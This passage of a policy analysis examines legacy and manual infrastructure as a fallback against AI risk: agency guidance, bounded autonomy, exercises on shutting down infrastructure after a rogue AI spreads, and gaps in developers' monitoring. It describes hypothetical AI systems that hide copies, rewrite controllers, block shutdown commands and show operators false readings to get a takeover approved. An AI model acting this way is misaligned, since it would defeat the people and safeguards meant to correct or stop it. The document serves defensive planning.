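Some owners are already going further than either camp recommends. Rob Lee of Dragos wrote after the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting that early adopters were putting AI controllers directly into operations. His *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (Dragos, 2026) mentions serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Until recently, most industrial AI did supporting work such as forecasting, and people kept direct control of critical decisions.

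Lee blames pressure from chief executives, boards and investors, and thinks owners would adopt the same products more slowly if they weren't called AI. He gives no count of deployments, and his company sells monitoring for industrial networks. His account could be true even if adoption is slow overall, since every technology has early adopters. But it is still a warning sign for safety-critical industries, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing and regulation to slow adoption.

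He also asks what an owner would do if an AI supplier went bankrupt overnight. A plant could go back to its old controller unless it had scrapped the controller and retrained its staff. Keeping old equipment in reserve therefore protects against a supplier's bankruptcy as well as a hostile AI system, which may make the cost easier to justify.

### What nine agencies ask of operators

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published principles for using AI in OT. Under these principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, check that a plant needs it, set up rules and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

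The guidance describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict a generator's failure 30 days in advance. The software needs the generator's past readings and maintenance records. Many old machines lack standard data formats or spare computing power, so an owner would probably have to add hardware or software to get the readings out. The agencies advise sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system standing access back in. This is good advice, because the software needs only data to predict a failure, so the owner can use it and still block commands from outside.

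Connections that come with the equipment are harder to avoid. Some new industrial devices have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. The agencies tell owners to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant link to its manufacturer, and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features. A national electricity company could negotiate such terms, but a town that buys one controller every ten years will probably get the standard contract.

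For AI that influences control, the agencies want a person involved in decisions, logs that distinguish the AI system's actions from everyone else's, and limits beyond which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance is voluntary and covers only AI that the owner knows about.

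### CSIRO's review

Staff also use AI that their employer has not approved, which is known as shadow AI. This is one of the risks in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The review sorts 226 sources on critical infrastructure and frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose systems, including language models and agents.

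Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without an employer's approval, can expose details of a plant that has no network connection. If an engineer photographs a wiring diagram that existed only on paper and asks a public chatbot to explain it, the diagram's contents are now on another company's servers.

Thapa and colleagues organise the risks around five questions: what new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how a compromise enters, how failures spread between systems, who really has control, and whether organisations can respond. The question of how failures spread is the most relevant to old infrastructure. If two very different old waterworks rely on the same AI model for advice, a single compromise of the model could affect both. Adding AI can therefore remove some of the protection that comes from differences between systems, even if no old equipment is replaced.

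That risk is plausible but not well established. Only 23 of the review's sources dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities, and the review describes the evidence as sparse. It also excluded speculative discussions of AI risk that had no concrete connection to infrastructure, so it does not assess takeover scenarios.

Their most useful proposal for operators is to measure the time from the start of a problem until it is contained. Research on AI security tends to measure how well or how quickly software detects an attack. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in two seconds, an operator takes ten minutes to check it, a manager takes 20 to approve a shutdown, and a technician takes 15 to carry it out. Containment takes about 45 minutes, whereas AI models in Booz Allen Hamilton's laboratory test reached the control network in just over 16. Improving the detector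 could save at most two seconds, but authorising the operator to act without the manager would save 20 minutes.

The review also favours "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has limited permissions, connections and ability to do harm, and people can undo its actions.

### Bounded autonomy

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), Puneet Sharma and Christer Pursiainen of UiT The Arctic University of Norway develop a similar idea for AI that acts in the physical world. They start by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data, such as the daily rise and fall in electricity demand. But crises often involve combinations of failures that nobody has seen before, when an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People are better at making sense of new situations, but stress and too much information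 impair their judgement. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that neither people nor AI should be in sole charge, and that the right division of work depends on the task.

| Mode | What people do | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety limits beforehand | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and step in if necessary | Predictive maintenance, steady running |
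| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

A plant might use several modes at once or switch between them. The important step is from the second mode, where the AI system's action goes ahead unless somebody stops it, to the third, where somebody has to approve the action first.

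This is a sensible way to manage an AI system that makes honest mistakes. It is less reliable against one that wants to keep control, because an operator who sees false readings might approve every step of a takeover. Sharma and Pursiainen do not test their scheme or explain how operators would notice that the plant should switch modes when the AI system has an incentive to hide the reason.

The limits are most convincing when the AI system cannot change them. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. Old equipment can sometimes provide these functions cheaply. For example, an AI system could choose when to run a pump while the existing controller kept the water level between six and eight metres. That arrangement would fail if the AI system could also rewrite the controller's program, a weakness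 that a relief valve does not have.

The EU's AI Act will require something similar for AI safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply. Where appropriate, such systems must have built-in constraints that they cannot override. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include these duties, had also been delayed, with an amendment postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028.

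### Telephone switch-offs

Old control equipment mostly disappears one unit at a time, but telephone companies close whole networks on dates announced in advance. BT plans to switch off Britain's traditional telephone network on 31 January 2027. It originally aimed for December 2025, but moved the date in 2024 after some vulnerable people's emergency alarms failed during the change to digital lines. In the United States, AT&T intends to close most of its copper network by the end of 2029.

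A copper line carries power from the telephone exchange, so a simple corded phone keeps working when the building has no electricity. A phone that runs through a broadband router needs power on site. Ofcom, the British regulator, expects providers to offer people who depend on their landline a way to call the emergency services for at least one hour during a power cut. That minimum would have been too short in Ukraine in 2015, when Kyivoblenergo's substations were disconnected for three hours.

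Utilities have used copper lines to talk to crews and to reach distant pumping stations. Losing the lines to crews removes part of the backup that Frye and Hodgson of MITRE wanted to preserve. When a pumping station loses its line, the owner has to install another link, often a cellular one. The station was already connected, so this does not count as a new connection in the calculation above. But a badly configured cellular link may be much easier for an outsider to find than a private telephone circuit.

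Copper lines were never a complete defence against a software attack, because British telephone exchanges have been computerised since the 1980s and disabling them would have cut off the copper lines too. The main advantage of copper lines was that they did not depend on the local electricity supply.

Because the date is known, utilities can prepare for this loss more easily than for the gradual loss of manual skills. A utility can list every alarm, pump and telephone that uses a copper line, install radios or batteries, and practise without the old network while it is still available as a backup. But the telephone company chooses the date, and it saves money by closing the network whether or not every waterworks is ready.

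A backup can be very hard to restore once it is gone. In February 2010 the US Coast Guard began shutting down LORAN-C, a chain of radio transmitters that ships had used for navigation. An upgraded version could also have supplied accurate time to power grids and telephone networks if satellite signals failed. In December 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for satellite timing within two years, if money was available. The deadline passed without one, and the Coast Guard had already demolished some of the old towers.

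## Disconnecting and shutting down infrastructure in response to a rogue AI

A government that had lost control of an AI system might switch off some of its own infrastructure to stop the system from spreading. Old equipment could help, because a plant that can run without networks can stay open while they are down. But it could also make some infrastructure harder to shut down, because a hand valve at a distant pumping station can't be closed remotely.

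### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND put this decision to 50 players in its Robot Insurgency exercise. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months starting in spring 2025, in which the players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers.

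In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and had begun taking over factories.

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down the systems at risk but doubted that the United States could do so on a wide scale. They did not know what to unplug, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which ranges from dams to banks. They wanted manual backups and shutdown switches. Some thought the switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command. In one run, players pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised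 the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise a shutdown.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but it did not test whether a shutdown would work. The players' ignorance of what could be disconnected may partly reflect who took part. Smith and colleagues say they invited serving officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. An engineer from a power company would have known much more, at least about that company's own area.

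Even a successful shutdown can come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is one participant's account of another exercise, based on *AI 2027*, in which the players took a few months to unplug all the servers internationally. By then, a very capable AI system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to regain power. The game's result depended on what the players believed such a system could do.

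### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework for loss of control offers a way to decide what to switch off. Containment works by cutting an AI system off from the five kinds of infrastructure it needs, which he calls its "survival dependencies". He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people, from data centres to power.

The best way to disconnect infrastructure depends on whether the AI system is working against people. An accidental loss of control might begin when many AI systems that trade electricity react to one another faster than people can follow. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when they pass safety limits. If a circuit breaker fails, it should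 leave the system disconnected.

A hostile AI system would adapt to whatever people did, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation against it. Officials would take increasingly severe measures, with higher-ranking people authorising each step, and would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes:

| Class | What people restrict | Against a hostile AI system | After an accidental loss of control |
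|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human approval of actions |
| 1 | Data centres, networks and robots more widely | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power and production | Shutdown despite catastrophic harm to people | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

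Containment does not delete the AI system, so people have to remove it before they restore what they switched off. A hostile system might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, so a shutdown could last much longer than it took to stop the system's activity, in which case a water tower with two days' supply would not be enough.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although a Class 2 shutdown would need extremely strong evidence of a threat. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it. Officials could easily wait for better evidence until a shutdown no longer worked.

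Several groups have published other response plans. Gruetzemacher singles out a playbook from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as thorough and relatively specific. He also cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the conditions for loss of control, by the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment on national resilience, and by The Future Society on responding to AI incidents.

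AI developers have the best chance of stopping an incident at Class 0. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, staff must pause the AI agent's activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. In a report on an earlier model, Anthropic found that its monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Given these results, governments shouldn't count on developers to stop every incident before it reaches the power grid.

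### Global options

If a rogue AI had spread around the world, a government might look for a single measure that could reach it everywhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how much the pulses would harm the AI system's computers, but they could cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. Another option is to shut down the global internet, but it has so many alternative routes that some traffic would probably get through. Disconnecting it by hand would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, as well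 as near-unanimous international agreement. The third option is to release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

He concludes that preventing a crisis and planning with other countries before one happens matter more than any of the three. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to those measures, which are the ones where old switches and valves matter most.

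### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of resilience. One keeps containment physically possible. For example, every large power station could keep a manual shutdown that no software can block, and require two people to be present for a restart. The other makes containment survivable by securing food, medicine, water and power for the population while parts of the infrastructure are off. He argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable.

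A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that doing nothing carries a probability *p* of a loss of 1,000, in whatever units one likes, and that a shutdown costs 100 and would certainly prevent the loss. The shutdown is worthwhile if

p × 1,000 > 100, so p > 10%

If manual backups and stored supplies cut the cost of the shutdown to 30, it is worthwhile if

p × 1,000 > 30, so p > 3%

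Suppose officials receive 20 warnings over the years, each with a 5% chance of being real. On average, one is real. Without backups, shutting down every time would cause total losses of 2,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000. With backups, the shutdowns would cause losses of only 600, so the policy would be worthwhile even though backups do nothing to the AI system.

The calculation should also account for Vermeer's doubts about whether a shutdown would work. If it worked only half the time, it would prevent half as much loss on average, and the thresholds would double to 20% and 6%. Backups would still help, but officials would need stronger evidence before acting.

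These figures are invented, and the method is unreliable when the possible loss is very large. If an AI takeover counted as a loss of a million, a shutdown that caused a loss of 100 would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. Nobody can tell a 0.01% risk of takeover from a 0.001% risk, so the calculation would justify a shutdown on almost any suspicion. Officials, however, have a political reason to avoid shutdowns. An official who acted on every 5% warning would be wrong 19 times out of 20, and might well lose the authority to order another shutdown after the first mistake.

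Gruetzemacher adds that preparation might deter a hostile AI system, because a threat to cut the power is more believable from a country that can cope without it. This assumes the system knows about the preparations and would rather wait than take the risk.

### Which backups help in which shutdown

Old equipment reduces the harm from some shutdowns much more than from others. If the government disconnected the networks, a town could run its water system by hand, as Plymouth did in July 2026. But if the government cut the power, electric pumps without a generator would stop, whether the station was old or new, and a hand switch couldn't restart them. The town would have the water in its tower, and after that it would need a generator and diesel.

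*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to return to legacy or manual operation, so that they could rebuild a service without AI if their AI systems became untrustworthy. Jackson accepts that such fallbacks cost money and run less efficiently. He also wants data centres to be able to cut off one misbehaving AI system without shutting down the whole building, which may also be running systems for hospitals or banks. Like a diesel generator, a selective switch makes a shutdown less disruptive, but it requires newer equipment rather than older.

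### Switching off equipment without remote control

A control room can open a remotely controlled breaker in seconds, but someone has to drive to a manual one. In the illustrative region with 200 sites and 150 trained people, 75 pairs could visit every site in about three hours if each visit took an hour, including driving. An AI system might need only minutes to reach a plant's controls.

The delay usually matters little, though. A pump with no electronics can't run an AI system or take orders from one, so there is usually no reason to switch it off. The exceptions are manual equipment that supplies something the AI system needs, such as gas for a data centre's turbines or water for its cooling. Closing a valve by hand is slower than using a remote switch, but software can't reopen it, whereas an AI system that had taken over the control room might block or reverse a remote command.

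The newest equipment may be the easiest to shut down centrally. The Center for a New American Security has proposed AI chips that would stop working without regular authorisation, according to Axios. Existing versions of this mechanism would need to be made harder to bypass, and countries with AI chips would have to agree to build it into all of them. Chips already in use without the mechanism would become legacy equipment that could not be shut down this way.

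A central shutdown also requires a list of what exists and who controls it. Nobody has a complete list, and many owners don't even have a central list of the remote access points to their own control systems. Old equipment makes the list harder to compile because it is often undocumented and risky to scan for.

Private companies own much of this equipment, so officials would have to work with them quickly in a crisis and should already know whom to contact. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the previous framework for cooperation between government and operators, and that the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement in July 2026.

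Cutting the public power supply would also fail to shut down data centres with their own gas turbines. Officials would have to cut off the gas as well, or send people to the data centres.

### Restarting the grid

Restarting a power grid is much harder than shutting it down. Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls have to run before the generator does. After a complete blackout, operators therefore need to perform a "black start". They begin with a few stations that can start on their own, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with a diesel engine or batteries. They use these to energise a line to a larger station, start that one, and reconnect customers in small blocks. Throughout, they have to keep supply and demand closely matched, or the new network collapses and they have to start again.

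A storm blacked out all of South Australia in September 2016. The grid operator had contracted two power stations to help restart the grid, but neither worked as planned. Operators restored power with the help of a link to neighbouring Victoria. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025. Spain's operators used hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco to restore power to nearly all customers by the next morning.

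Both recoveries were fast, and both relied on neighbours whose power was still on. A Class 2 shutdown might cover the neighbours too, so every region would depend on its own restart stations, some of which might fail despite having passed their tests, as happened in South Australia. On the other hand, an orderly shutdown would leave equipment in better condition than a storm or a cyberattack would, and operators could charge batteries and position crews beforehand. It is uncertain how much this would help, because no country has deliberately switched off its whole grid and then restarted it.

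Old infrastructure could help restore power after a shutdown. A hydroelectric station that staff can start by hand needs little more than water, a small source of power and people who know the procedure. If those people have all retired, or a vital relay has no replacement, the station may be useless. Large transformers are a worse problem, because manufacturers often build them to order and replacing one can take years. Restarting would also be dangerous if a hostile AI system had altered the controllers before the shutdown, since operators would be handing control back to equipment they couldn't trust.

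### What the 2026 programmes pay for

US policy has been moving roughly in the direction Gruetzemacher recommends, though more because of hostile states and criminals than rogue AI. Geller (2026) reports in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that the government has shifted its cybersecurity strategy from prevention towards resilience.

The clearest example of planning for disconnection is CI Fortify, which CISA launched in May 2026. CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026) says the aim is to keep essential services running without the internet or outside suppliers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", and to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. The Australian guide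 *CI Fortify* (2026), published in July, covers isolating vital control systems and points to related British and Canadian programmes.

According to SecurityWeek, isolation is meant to avoid a complete shutdown. It gives officials an option between doing nothing and turning off the water. Isolation would also help against a rogue AI, as long as the AI was not already inside the plant's controls. An isolated plant with a compromised controller would still need people who could run it by hand.

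CI Fortify therefore covers isolation and backups, but most of the new money is for other things. In October 2026 Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute announced a $10 million programme for up to 500 small utilities (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). That averages $20,000 each if all 500 take part, for monitoring tools, help installing them, and training. The tools identify the devices on a utility's network, so they would help with the missing inventory, but the programme doesn't pay to isolate equipment or add manual backups.

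The Water Watch Center also concentrates on defending networks. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted it by late November and that utilities in 26 states had signed up. This is a good start for a centre launched in August, but the United States has about 50,000 community water systems.

Public grants are larger per project and less specific. The EPA has announced $11.75 million for ten projects, an average of more than $1 million each, to protect midsize and large drinking water systems against cyberattacks and extreme weather. None of it is for the smallest systems. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid* (2026) announces additional money for states, territories and tribes to modernise energy infrastructure and make the grid more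 reliable. Modernisation could add better monitoring and selective switches, but it could also remove a substation's last hand-operated breaker unless the grant requires the owner to keep it.

Meanwhile, CISA has ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators, according to *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026). The head of an industry group blamed severe budget cuts. Small utilities now have to prepare for months of isolation with less free help in finding their weaknesses.

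Direct federal support for analogue equipment has been modest, and the pilot under the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act covered only the energy sector. A town that wanted a float switch as a backup control for its water tower would probably have to pay for it itself. The switch would cost far less than $20,000, but someone would still have to test it every year.
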